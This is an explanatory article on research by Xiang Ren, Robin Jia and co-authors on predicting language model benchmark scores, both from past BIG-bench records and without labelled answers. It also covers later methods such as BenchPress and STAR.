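# Xiang Ren and Robin Jia on predicting language model capabilities

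## What did Ren, Jia and their co-authors set out to predict?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Researchers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Testing takes time and money, and a model's score depends on its size, the wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples in the prompt, so nobody runs every test that might matter. Performance prediction means estimating a score without running the test, or without having the answers needed to mark it.

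Xiang Ren and Robin Jia, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, co-authored two papers in 2023 on predicting language model capabilities. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used records of past tests to predict the results of other tests. In the easiest setting, the best predictors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) estimated a model's accuracy on new questions without an answer key. On average, these estimates were about as good as those from marking the model's answers to 40 questions.

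Qinyuan Ye led the first paper, with Harvey Yiyun Fu as second author. Fu led the second, with Ye as second author, and Albert Xu joined them. Ren and Jia are listed last on both. The two papers appeared in December 2023 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, the companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing. Ren heads USC's Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery Lab, which aims for trustworthy language systems that need few labelled examples, according to USC ISI's page on him. Jia leads the ALLeGRo Lab, whose name stands for AI, language, learning, generalization and robustness.

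### The two problems

Both papers concern in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, a user can paste in three reviews with the right label after each, add a fourth without a label, and let the model fill in the missing label. Each labelled example is called a "shot", so this is a three-shot prompt, while a zero-shot prompt has only the question.

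The method is quick and takes few resources, but its results are uneven. Fu and colleagues note that it does surprisingly well on some tasks people find hard, such as trivia and riddles, but scores near zero on some text-editing and spelling tasks that look easy. The choice of examples and the wording of the prompt also affect the score.

The first paper's problem takes four inputs: the model family (a set of models of different sizes built in the same way, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's PaLM), the number of parameters, the task and the number of shots. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The output is a score between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with four experiment records, the last of them incomplete:

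| Model family | Parameters | Task | Shots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 billion | Strategy questions | 0 | 0.48 |
| BIG-G T=1 | 8 billion | Elementary maths | 3 | 0.19 |
| PaLM | 64 billion | Describing a line of code | 2 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3 | 6 billion | Elementary maths | 1 | ? |

The predictor receives little more than the task's name, and none of its questions. All it can learn about elementary maths, for example, is how various models have done on it before and what type of score the task uses.

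The second paper deals with new tasks, which have no past scores to learn from. The goal is to predict how accurately a language model will answer a set of unlabelled test questions with a given prompt, using other datasets whose answers are known (typically 100 or more questions each). The method removes the need to label the test questions, but the model still has to answer all of them, because the estimate is based on its confidence in its answers. The first paper's method avoids running the model, but only works for tasks that other models have already attempted.

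Ren, Jia and their co-authors give practical reasons for predicting performance. Users want to know how large a model and how many shots their task needs. Developers want to spend a limited testing budget on the most informative tasks and skip those whose results can be predicted from the others. For researchers, the abilities that are hard to predict deserve a closer look. Fu and colleagues, who study in-context learning, add that it appeals most to people with only a handful of labelled examples, and loses much of that appeal if they have to build a labelled test set first. If the questions are medical or legal, a professional has to write the answers.

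Neither paper makes an argument about AI risk. The first comes closest to that debate by addressing emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Earlier work had described these abilities as unpredictable, and Ye and colleagues wanted to measure how unpredictable they are.

### BIG-bench and its records

Learning from past results requires many of them, on many tasks, in a common format. In 2023 the obvious source was BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. Researchers from many institutions contributed its tasks, and Ren is among its several hundred authors. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) counts 204 tasks. Their subjects range from linguistics and biology to social bias and software development. BIG-bench's stated purpose included extrapolating the future capabilities of language models, and its organisers had run many models on the tasks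 and published the scores.

Ye and colleagues filtered these scores before using them:

- They kept tasks that consist of a fixed file of questions and removed those that run as programs.
- They removed the T0 and T5 models, which had only 14 records each.
- They kept three kinds of score: exact match with the right answer, multiple-choice grade, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. This step kept 93% of the records that had reached it.
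- They removed entries that merely average several subtasks.
- They removed subtasks with fewer than 100 questions, where luck moves the score too much.
- They removed subtasks on which every model scored zero.

That left 56,143 records, covering 51 models from 6 families at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 shots. The records span 134 BIG-bench tasks, divided into 313 subtasks, which the paper then calls "tasks". If every model had attempted every subtask at every number of shots, there would be 79,815 records, so the data covers about 70% of the possible combinations.

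The last rule in the list keeps a predictor from earning easy credit by guessing zero for tasks that always yield zero. But it also removes every task that no model of the time could do at all, including any that a later, stronger model might be the first to do.

Four of the six model families also come from Google, which limits their variety. Three of these are versions of BIG-G, a series Google trained for the benchmark: BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1, which differ in how much randomness goes into the output, and BIG-G Sparse, which uses a different internal design. The fourth is PaLM. The other two families are OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. All six date from May 2020 to June 2022, and their models range from 2 million to 540 billion parameters.

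Researchers went on using BIG-bench Hard longer than any other part of BIG-bench. It consists of 23 tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported that leading models scored above 90% on it and that it no longer appeared in the latest evaluation reports. The records that Ye and colleagues used therefore describe models with plenty of room to improve on these tasks, which the strongest models no longer have.

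### How to score a prediction

The first paper reports two measures of error. Root mean square error, or RMSE, squares the gap between each predicted score $\hat{y}_i$ and the true score $y_i$, averages the squares over all $n$ predictions, and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. The other measure, R², compares the predictor with someone who always guesses the average true score $\bar{y}$:

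$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(\bar{y} - y_i)^2}$$

A perfect predictor gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0.

RMSE and R² belong together because an RMSE means little until one knows how much the scores vary. The first paper's best predictors have, after rounding, an RMSE of 0.05 and an R² of 0.95. Their mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. An R² of 0.95 means that this is 5% of the mean squared error from always guessing the average, so that error is 0.0025 ÷ 0.05 = 0.05. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so always guessing the average would typically miss by about 22 points out of 100, compared with 5 for the predictors.

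Ye and colleagues warn against relying on RMSE or R² alone, especially when comparing groups of records. Suppose the scores on a task vary so little that guessing their average gives an RMSE of only 0.03. A predictor with an RMSE of 0.05 looks as accurate on that task as it would on any other, but its R² is about −1.8 because it does far worse than guessing the average.

The second paper uses mean absolute error, or MAE, the plain average of the gaps between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and the estimate was 66%, the error is 6 points. Fu and colleagues average first over the prompts for one dataset and then over datasets:

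$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{D \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{|C_D|}\sum_{c \in C_D}\left|\text{acc}_{D,c} - \widehat{\text{acc}}_{D,c}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the collection of test datasets, $C_D$ is the set of prompts for dataset $D$, and the hat marks the estimate. For open-ended questions, "accuracy" is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

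An RMSE of 0.05 is harder to achieve than an MAE of 5 points, because RMSE is never smaller than MAE and the gap widens when a few predictions are far off. For example, if three predictions miss by 2 points and a fourth by 14, the MAE is 5 points and the RMSE is about 7.

### Where the idea came from

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size, training data and computing budget to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a user cannot tell from it whether a model can do arithmetic. Ye and colleagues describe their study as a loose extension of the work on scaling laws. They predict scores on particular tasks, based on the task and the number of shots as well as the model's size, and they use a learning algorithm to find the pattern instead of assuming a formula, as scaling laws do.

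The closer predecessor is NLPERF, a system that Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020), before large language models dominated the field. Most papers on translation and related problems test a method on only a few language pairs. NLPERF predicts results for the untested pairs from features such as the amount of training data, the average sentence length and the distance between the two languages.

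Xia and colleagues also compared NLPERF with ten published machine-translation researchers at predicting BLEU, a translation score that usually falls between 1 and 40. With past results in front of them, the researchers had an RMSE of 7.29, against 12.64 for guessing the average, so experience helped. NLPERF, a fairly ordinary algorithm using a table of old results, did better, with an RMSE of 6.04.

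The same study addressed which few datasets to test on when one cannot test on all of them. For some problems, results on five well-chosen datasets predicted results on the rest about as well as results on nearly the full collection did. For one word-translation problem, the five language pairs researchers used most often were close to the worst choice the search found. Ye and colleagues say this result inspired their own search for a small, informative subset of BIG-bench.

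Ren and Jia had each already done related work. In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) assembled 160 language tasks with only a few training examples each, and divided them into "seen" tasks for models to learn from and "unseen" tasks to test them on. They wanted to make models better at the unseen tasks and did not try to predict the scores. But the second 2023 paper uses the same seen/unseen division and takes two of its three collections of datasets from *CrossFit*.

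*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, including Jia, 2021; formally published in 2023) bears on why prediction should work at all. The researchers compared 20 ways of building a question-answering system on 32 benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked the systems alike. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put every pair of systems in the same order, and treated anything above 0.8 as high. Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, the correlations were mostly between about 0.8 and 0.94, with a low of 0.69.

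If benchmarks agree that much, a result on one can help predict results on the others. But the systems ranked quite differently on bAbI, a set of artificial, program-generated puzzles. The 2023 study of BIG-bench adopted rank correlation as an additional check on its predictions.

### Inside and outside the records

How hard a prediction is depends on how it relates to the known results. Ye and colleagues call it interpolation when the combination is new but each of its parts appears in those results. The incomplete record for GPT-3 counts as interpolation if the known results include that GPT-3 model on other tasks, other models on elementary maths, and other one-shot results. In mathematics, the word has a stricter meaning, which is estimating a value between known points.

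Two of the four inputs, the number of shots and the number of parameters, are quantities, so a prediction can extrapolate beyond the largest value in the records. Extrapolating to a model larger than any in the records is the case that matters to anyone who wants to know what the next generation of models will do. Model families and tasks are names, so they have no range to extrapolate beyond, but the predictor has almost no information about a task with no records.

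Xia and colleagues' tests of NLPERF had already shown how much the difference can matter. When they used it to predict translation quality for varying amounts of training data, the RMSE was 1.83 BLEU points for Turkish to English but 9.97 for Portuguese to English, because the true Portuguese scores were high and only two other results in the records reached that level. NLPERF also made poor predictions for translation into Spanish from Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina, where the sentences were much shorter than any in its training records.

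Ye and colleagues work mainly with interpolation, confine extrapolation to some preliminary experiments in an appendix, and list this among their study's limitations.

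## Can past results fill in the tests nobody has run?

The BIG-bench records can be arranged in a table with models in the rows and tasks in the columns, and about 30% of the cells are empty. Film-streaming services have similar tables of customers' film ratings. They use a customer's ratings, and those of people with similar tastes, to predict how she would rate a film she hasn't seen. Ye and colleagues took four of their seven predictors from research on these recommender systems, treating each model as a customer and each task at a given number of shots as a film.

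### The seven predictors

The simplest predictor adds three numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all known scores, $b_u$ is how far model $u$ tends to score above or below that average, and $b_i$ is the same for task $i$. Suppose the average score is 0.30, a certain model usually scores 0.10 above average, and scores on three-shot arithmetic are usually 0.15 below average. The predicted score is then 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.25. This additive baseline assumes that a better model is better by the same margin on every task, so it cannot describe a model that is strong at arithmetic and weak at translation.

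The second predictor, adapted from singular value decomposition (SVD), adds a term for such strengths and weaknesses:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_u^{\top} p_i$$

Each model has a short list of numbers $q_u$ and each task has a list $p_i$ of the same length, all learned from the known scores. The last term multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. If the lists in the invented example had one entry each, 0.4 for the model and 0.2 for the task, the prediction would rise by 0.08 to 0.33.

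One nearest-neighbour method finds the models whose scores are most like the target model's and averages their scores on the task, giving closer matches more weight. The other finds similar tasks and averages the target model's scores on them.

These four methods use the number of parameters only to tell models apart, while the other three treat it as a quantity. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the records by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has more than 10 billion parameters. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums.

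The trees and the MLP receive the same inputs:

- a yes-or-no input for each model family, each model, each task and each type of score;
- the number of shots;
- the number of parameters, counted in three ways (all of them, those outside the layer that turns words into numbers, and a version adjusted for the amount of computation), plus the logarithm of each count.

### Easy gaps and hard gaps

Ye and colleagues first divided the records at random into ten parts and predicted each part in turn, using the others to train and tune the predictors. The additive baseline reached an R² of 0.71 and the SVD method 0.81. The nearest-neighbour methods both reached about 0.90 and the random forest 0.94. Boosted trees and the MLP tied for the highest R², 0.951, with an RMSE of 0.050. Training the MLP took less than 90 seconds on one graphics card.

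Records from one model family also helped predict results for another. When the MLP was trained only on the few available Gopher records, its R² on Gopher was 0.74. Adding the other families' records raised it to 0.87.

But a random split is generous. To predict a model's two-shot score on a task, a predictor can often look up the same model's one-shot and three-shot scores on that task. Ye and colleagues therefore hid the records in larger blocks:

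| What the split hides together | MLP, R² | Boosted trees, R² | Additive baseline, R² | MLP, rank correlation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single records | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.61 |
| One model on one task, at every number of shots | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.706 | 0.52 |
| One family on one task at one number of shots, for every model size | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.658 | 0.55 |
| One family on one task, for every size and number of shots | 0.892 | 0.821 | 0.654 | 0.47 |
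| Several whole families on a whole group of tasks | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.42 |

The second row removes the same model's scores at other numbers of shots, but leaves the scores of smaller and larger models in its family. The third row removes those other models' scores at one number of shots and leaves the family's scores at the others, which made prediction slightly easier. In the fourth row, the predictor has no scores for that family on that task, so it has to combine other families' scores on the task with this family's scores on other tasks.

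The last split divides the families and the tasks into three groups each, then hides every score for one group of families on one group of tasks. This imitates the situation of a developer who has tested a new family on some tasks and wants to predict its scores on the rest. The MLP's predictions were much more accurate than those of boosted trees here, although the two had been about equally accurate on the random split.

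Ye and colleagues looked at individual predictions for hidden pairs of model family and task. When a prediction was accurate, the training records usually included either a similar family's attempt at the same task or the same family's attempt at a related subtask. Inaccurate predictions were often too high.

A predictor can achieve much of an R² of 0.860 just by capturing which tasks are hard. The last column of the table measures how well the MLP orders the results on a single task, using Kendall's rank correlation averaged over tasks. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.42 means that the MLP orders about 71 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance. The additive baseline's correlation in the same split is 0.37, or about 69 pairs in 100. So the MLP is far ahead of the baseline on R² but barely ahead at predicting which of two models will do better on a given task, which is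 often what a user wants to know. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the order is mostly luck on tasks where all the models score about the same.

On the random split, boosted trees ranked results better than the MLP did, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.61. The trees make more large errors, which lower R² sharply but have little effect on a ranking. Ye and colleagues recommend the MLP for predicting exact scores and trees for ranking, but on the hardest split the random forest beat the MLP by only 0.01, and boosted trees did worse than the MLP.

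### Which tasks are worth running?

Ye and colleagues turned the problem of a limited testing budget into a search for what they called "small-bench". Given a budget of $b$ tasks, the aim is to find the set $S$ whose results best recover a new family's scores on all the others:

$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq \mathcal{T},\; |S| = b}{\arg\max}\; R^2\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \times (\mathcal{T} \setminus S)\big)$$

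Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the full set of 313 tasks and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the new family. The budgets ranged from 4 to 42 tasks. To evaluate a set, the researchers treated each of the six families as the new one and reserved each of the other five in turn to guide the search. This gives 6 × 5 = 30 folds, and the set's final score is its average R² across them.

Trying every set is out of the question, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose even eight tasks from 313. The study compared several shortcuts:

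- Greedy search starts from nothing and keeps adding whichever task helps most. It needed 12,326 training runs, which took about five days.
- "Best of 5,000" draws 5,000 random sets of the required size and keeps the best.
- Clustering uses what the MLP has learned about each task. The task enters the network as a bare name, but training attaches a list of weights to that name, and similar tasks end up with similar weights. The method sorts the tasks into $b$ groups by these weights and picks the most central task from each.
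- Clustering with task value does the same, but picks only from the most valuable quarter of tasks. A task's value is the average R² of the random sets that included it.

The searches used only one of the 30 folds to save time, so a set could do well in the search but worse in the full evaluation. Greedy search was erratic, and a larger budget sometimes gave a worse result. Clustering matched or beat the best of 5,000 random sets, even though it doesn't try to maximise R². Adding task value kept performance level or improved it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good set needs tasks that are varied and individually informative.

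They also tested two subsets that researchers already used, BIG-bench Lite and BIG-bench Hard, and neither predicted the remaining scores well. Eight tasks from the best-of-5,000 search predicted them about as well as the 24 BIG-bench Hard subtasks that survived the filtering. The eight included four-digit multiplication, tracking the pieces in a chess game, physics problems and forming past tenses. Sixteen tasks picked at random also matched BIG-bench Hard.

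A poor subset can reverse a comparison between two models. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-3 Large with the 2-billion-parameter version of BIG-G T=1:

| Source of the scores | BIG-G wins | Tie | GPT-3 Large wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from BIG-bench Hard | 20.1% | 70.1% | 9.8% |
| Recovered from a 24-task small-bench | 19.1% | 56.3% | 24.6% |
| True scores on the full benchmark | 14.3% | 55.3% | 30.4% |

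BIG-bench Hard ranks the wrong model first, while small-bench correctly ranks GPT-3 Large first but understates its lead. This comparison covers one pair of models, chosen as an illustration.

BIG-bench Hard's creators did not intend it to represent all of BIG-bench, and Ye and colleagues accept that anyone with a specific aim, such as finding difficult tasks, should still choose tasks by hand.

A weakness of the small-bench results is that they depend on only six families. The thirty folds all reuse these six, three of which are versions of BIG-G. Whenever one version is treated as the new family, at least one of the others is still in the training records, so the test is easier than predicting results for a truly unfamiliar family. Ye and colleagues say that having so few families makes the results unstable.

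Later work had data on many more models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compares seven ways of choosing benchmarks on 11 tables of scores, one of which covers 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. It favours rules that score a selection by how well it predicts every benchmark, a goal close to the small-bench objective, and reports a negative result for rules based on measures of information.

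### BenchPress

Unlike the BIG-bench records, scores for newer models are scattered across announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered them into a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, including models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Only 23% of the cells have a score. BenchPress, their method for filling in the rest, builds on the finding that two numbers per model capture most of what the table contains.

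They give two pieces of evidence for this. When they hid known scores and tried to recover them, two factors worked better than one or than three or more. In parts of the table with no gaps, two factors also explained over 90% of the variation between models. This second result is less impressive than it sounds because the complete parts are small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13, and tables that small can't have many factors.

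The first factor is general capability, and a model with more of it tends to do better on all 133 benchmarks. The second factor has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

BenchPress makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log\big(s/(100-s)\big)$, which spreads out scores crowded near 0 or 100.
2. It rescales each benchmark to the same average and spread.
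3. It fits an overall level, a model effect, a benchmark effect and a product of two-number lists.
4. It reverses the first two steps to get back to ordinary scores.

The third step has the same form as the SVD method that came sixth out of seven on the 2023 random split. In 2026 this type of method was the most accurate of those that could fill every cell, and a small neural network did worse. Differences in the data probably explain much of the reversal. The 2023 MLP used 56,143 records and the size of every model, whereas BenchPress has 2,604 scores, and many developers no longer disclose their models' sizes.

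With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, against about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. That error compares well with the noise in the table, where changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5 points. It can't be compared with the 2023 RMSE of 0.05, because a median doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors. BenchPress also put 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92% of those at least five points apart. This task was easier than the one the 2023 predictors faced in their hardest split, because BenchPress was often given one of the two scores.

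GPT-5.5 was about as accurate when prompted to predict the hidden scores from those of similar models, with a median error of 4.7 points. Adding the names of the models and benchmarks to the prompt reduced the error to 3.5 points, possibly because GPT-5.5 had memorized some of the published results.

### Five benchmarks for the price of 133?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then repeated the small-bench exercise. They found that a model's scores on five benchmarks predict the rest of its public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). A set limited to cheaper benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points. Greedy search, which had been unreliable in 2023, worked well here, picking the same five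 benchmarks as an exhaustive check of all 142,506 sets of five from a shortlist of 30.

The 3.93 figure somewhat understates the error, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted each of the five known scores as a prediction with zero error.

A stricter test covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores for the new model to predict its other scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

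The known scores count as zero errors here too, which makes the last figure hard to trust. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. If ten are known, ten of its errors are zero by definition, and the median is no larger than the smallest of the 11 real errors. The published figure for that model is half a point. The result for five known scores is more trustworthy, because a typical model in the test had 34 scores and only about one error in seven was automatically zero.

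### Sparser tables and other methods

New models often have fewer than five scores. In *STAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested predictions from only one or two, using 285 models and 28 benchmarks, many of which test image understanding. They used 194 models released before 2025 to predict the scores of 91 newer ones. A standard factor method had a mean absolute error of 8.2 points, not far below the 9.7 points from averaging the model's mean score with the benchmark's. The two methods had almost the same RMSE, at 12.8 and 12.9.

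Information from outside the table improved the predictions. STAR's factor method also uses written descriptions of the models and benchmarks, which brought the mean absolute error down to 6.5 points. A language model then adjusts each estimate based on the evaluated model's family and closest rivals, which reduced the error to 5.7. A language model working from descriptions alone, without the factor method, had the largest error of all, at 16.6.

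Another approach is to train one general program to fill in any kind of table. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained theirs entirely on artificial tables in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. Given 15 benchmarks, it beat a standard regression method on an early version of the BenchPress data and on a table merged from several leaderboards, but did worse on the MMLU scores and on a table of text-embedding models.

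### When to trust a filled-in score

A median error says little about any particular prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for BenchPress to do well or badly, and eight held up on both of their measures of error. A prediction is more reliable when:

- many models have taken the benchmark, and their scores are not widely spread;
- another benchmark in the table closely tracks it;
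- the model already has many scores, and some other model has a very similar profile;
- the table includes models released shortly before it;
- the model is a reasoning model, or a high scorer in general.

The scores need to be correlated, but sharing a subject or a developer made no clear difference. The need for a similar model agrees with earlier work by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, and it seriously limits predictions for models unlike their predecessors.

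BenchPress combines most of these signs with a check on whether several prediction methods agree. Among the 20% of predictions it rates safest, the median error is 1.8 points. But its range for an individual score has to span about 27 points to contain the true score 90% of the time, so a prediction of 60 means roughly 46 to 74. A range that wide is enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but it can't replace the test when a few points matter.

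## Can accuracy on a new task be estimated without labelled answers?

BenchPress and the 2023 predictors need other models' scores on the same task. For new tasks with neither scores nor an answer key, Fu and colleagues estimate accuracy from the probabilities a language model assigns to its own answers.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers with a probability of 70% are correct. Its accuracy can then be estimated by averaging the probabilities. Most language models are not that well calibrated, but the 2023 method requires only that the mismatch between probability and accuracy follow a similar pattern from one dataset to the next. A program can then learn the pattern on labelled datasets and correct for it on a new one.

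### From confidence to accuracy

The method starts with a confidence score for every question. On multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability $p_y$ to each label $y$ in the set of options $\mathcal{Y}$, and the rest of the probability goes to text that isn't an option at all. The score is the chosen label's share of the total for all the labels:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\hat{y}}}{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p_{y}}$$

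If options A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the model picks A and the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

For open answers there is no fixed set of options, so Fu and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of the text that the model produces:

$$s(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log p_t(\hat{y}_t)$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $p_t(\hat{y}_t)$ is its probability. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 scores about 0.92. Unlike the first score, this one falls as confidence rises, reaching zero at complete certainty. It also grows with the length of the answer. The researchers tried perplexity, which corrects for length, but it worked less well.

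The method then sorts the scores for the whole dataset from lowest to highest. The resulting distribution is the dataset's confidence profile. To compare datasets of different sizes, the method reduces each profile to a list of percentiles, with 20 entries for small datasets and 100 for larger ones. For 1,000 questions and 100 entries, the list contains roughly every tenth score.

Finally, a small program called a meta-model learns to estimate accuracy from the list. Each training example pairs the percentiles for one labelled dataset and one prompt with the language model's actual accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried three meta-models. One finds the three most similar profiles and averages their accuracies, another is a two-layer neural network, and the third is XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees. Each language model needs its own meta-model for multiple-choice questions and another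 for open questions.

### The experiment

The study used two OPT models and two LLaMA models, all from Meta, with 6.7, 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its 91 datasets formed three collections: the 57 subjects of MMLU, 21 other multiple-choice datasets, and 13 sets of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Pairing each model with each collection gave 12 settings.

Each of the 42,360 observations is one model's accuracy on one dataset with one prompt. MMLU accounts for 34,200 of them because each of its subjects had 150 prompts, while every other dataset had 60. Collecting the observations took about 2,000 GPU hours.

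The researchers divided each collection into five parts, trained the meta-model on four and tested it on the fifth. The training data therefore never included the test datasets, though it could include similar ones. For example, MMLU has both high-school and college biology, and the other multiple-choice collection includes middle-school and high-school reading tests from the same source.

The study compared the meta-model with four simpler estimates:

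- **Average training accuracy** ignores the new dataset and guesses the model's average accuracy on the labelled ones.
- **Average confidence** takes the mean confidence score as the accuracy, which is right if the model is calibrated.
- **Temperature scaling** does the same after dividing the model's raw scores by one number, chosen on the labelled datasets, to make the probabilities more or less extreme.
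- **Average threshold confidence** finds a cut-off on a labelled dataset and counts every answer above it as correct.

The second and third work only for multiple choice, because a negative log-likelihood isn't on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison also included an oracle baseline, which uses the correct answers to some of the test questions. Its estimate is the model's accuracy on a random sample of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 questions. An estimate "worth 32 labels" has an error no larger than the oracle's with 32 questions.

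### Eight wins out of twelve

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy (%) | Best meta-model, MAE | Best simple baseline, MAE | Worth in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 31.1 | 5.42 | 5.26 | 32 |
| LLaMA-7B, other multiple choice | 39.0 | 5.22 | 6.32 | 32 |
| LLaMA-7B, open | 23.7 | 6.32 | 11.62 | 16 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 45.5 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 32 |
| LLaMA-13B, other multiple choice | 50.3 | 11.04 | 8.58 | 8 |
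| LLaMA-13B, open | 29.3 | 8.08 | 13.14 | 8 |
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 26.7 | 3.76 | 3.48 | 32 |
| OPT-6.7B, other multiple choice | 33.2 | 2.60 | 4.60 | 128 |
| OPT-6.7B, open | 17.5 | 6.46 | 8.38 | 16 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 26.8 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 32 |
| OPT-13B, other multiple choice | 33.7 | 2.54 | 2.72 | 128 |
| OPT-13B, open | 19.3 | 5.84 | 18.00 | 16 |

The meta-model beat every simple baseline in eight settings, where its error was 23.7% lower on average. Picking the best of three versions after the fact gives it some advantage in the table, but this doesn't matter much because using XGBoost every time would still have beaten every simple baseline in the same eight settings.

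Half of the meta-model's wins came on open questions, where two of the four baselines don't apply. It won four of the eight multiple-choice settings and lost the other four. Two of the multiple-choice wins were very narrow: 5.00 against 5.10 for LLaMA-13B on MMLU, and 2.54 against 2.72 for OPT-13B on the other multiple-choice questions. The first is effectively a tie, since the 5.00 has a standard deviation of 0.62.

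The average saving of 40 labels per task comes from the last column. Two settings save 128 labels each, which together is more than half of the total. The median saving is 32, and the other ten settings average about 22.

To see what 128 labels buy, suppose a model's true accuracy is $p$ and someone marks $n$ randomly chosen answers. The standard error of the result is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

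OPT-13B gets about 34% of the non-MMLU multiple-choice questions right. An accuracy estimate from 128 labelled answers has a standard error of √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 128), or about 4.2 points, and an expected absolute error of about 0.8 times that, or 3.3 points. The study's figure is a little lower, at 2.76 points, partly because the samples came from test sets of limited size. With 40 labelled answers, the estimate would be off by about 6 points on average. The meta-model therefore saves a modest amount of work in a typical setting, unless the labels need an expert.

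The worst case is LLaMA-13B on the same collection, where the meta-model's error was 11.04 points. That was barely better than the 11.40 from guessing the average, and worse than the 8.58 from plain average confidence. LLaMA-13B was the most accurate of the four models and the hardest to predict overall. A user could not have detected the meta-model's failure from the confidence scores without labels.

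### Near-chance scores and other limits

For both OPT models, the meta-model did worse on MMLU than simply predicting the average accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25%, and the OPT models scored about 27%. Many subjects have only about 100 test questions, so the score of a model guessing at random would differ from 25% by about 3.5 points on average. Predicting the average was off by 3.48 points for OPT-6.7B, so a better method had almost nothing left to predict.

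Accuracy estimates could help choose a prompt. Fu and colleagues used XGBoost to pick the prompt with the highest estimated accuracy for each dataset. The chosen prompts beat the average prompt in only 7 of 12 settings and achieved 15.6% of the gain that the actual best prompt would have given.

More unlabelled questions helped. In the setting with the lowest error, going from 200 to 1,000 questions cut the average error from 3.92 to 2.56 points. The number of percentiles made little difference. Describing each dataset by the model's internal representation of the questions raised the average error from 6.27 to 8.34 points, and combining that representation with the confidence profile gave an error of 7.36 points.

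The study excluded the kinds of models most people now use. All four models it tested had only been pretrained on text. Fu and colleagues left out models further trained to follow instructions because that training might have included the test datasets, and they noted OpenAI's report that such training can damage calibration. They also left out models with more than 13 billion parameters.

### The confidence profile on a newer model

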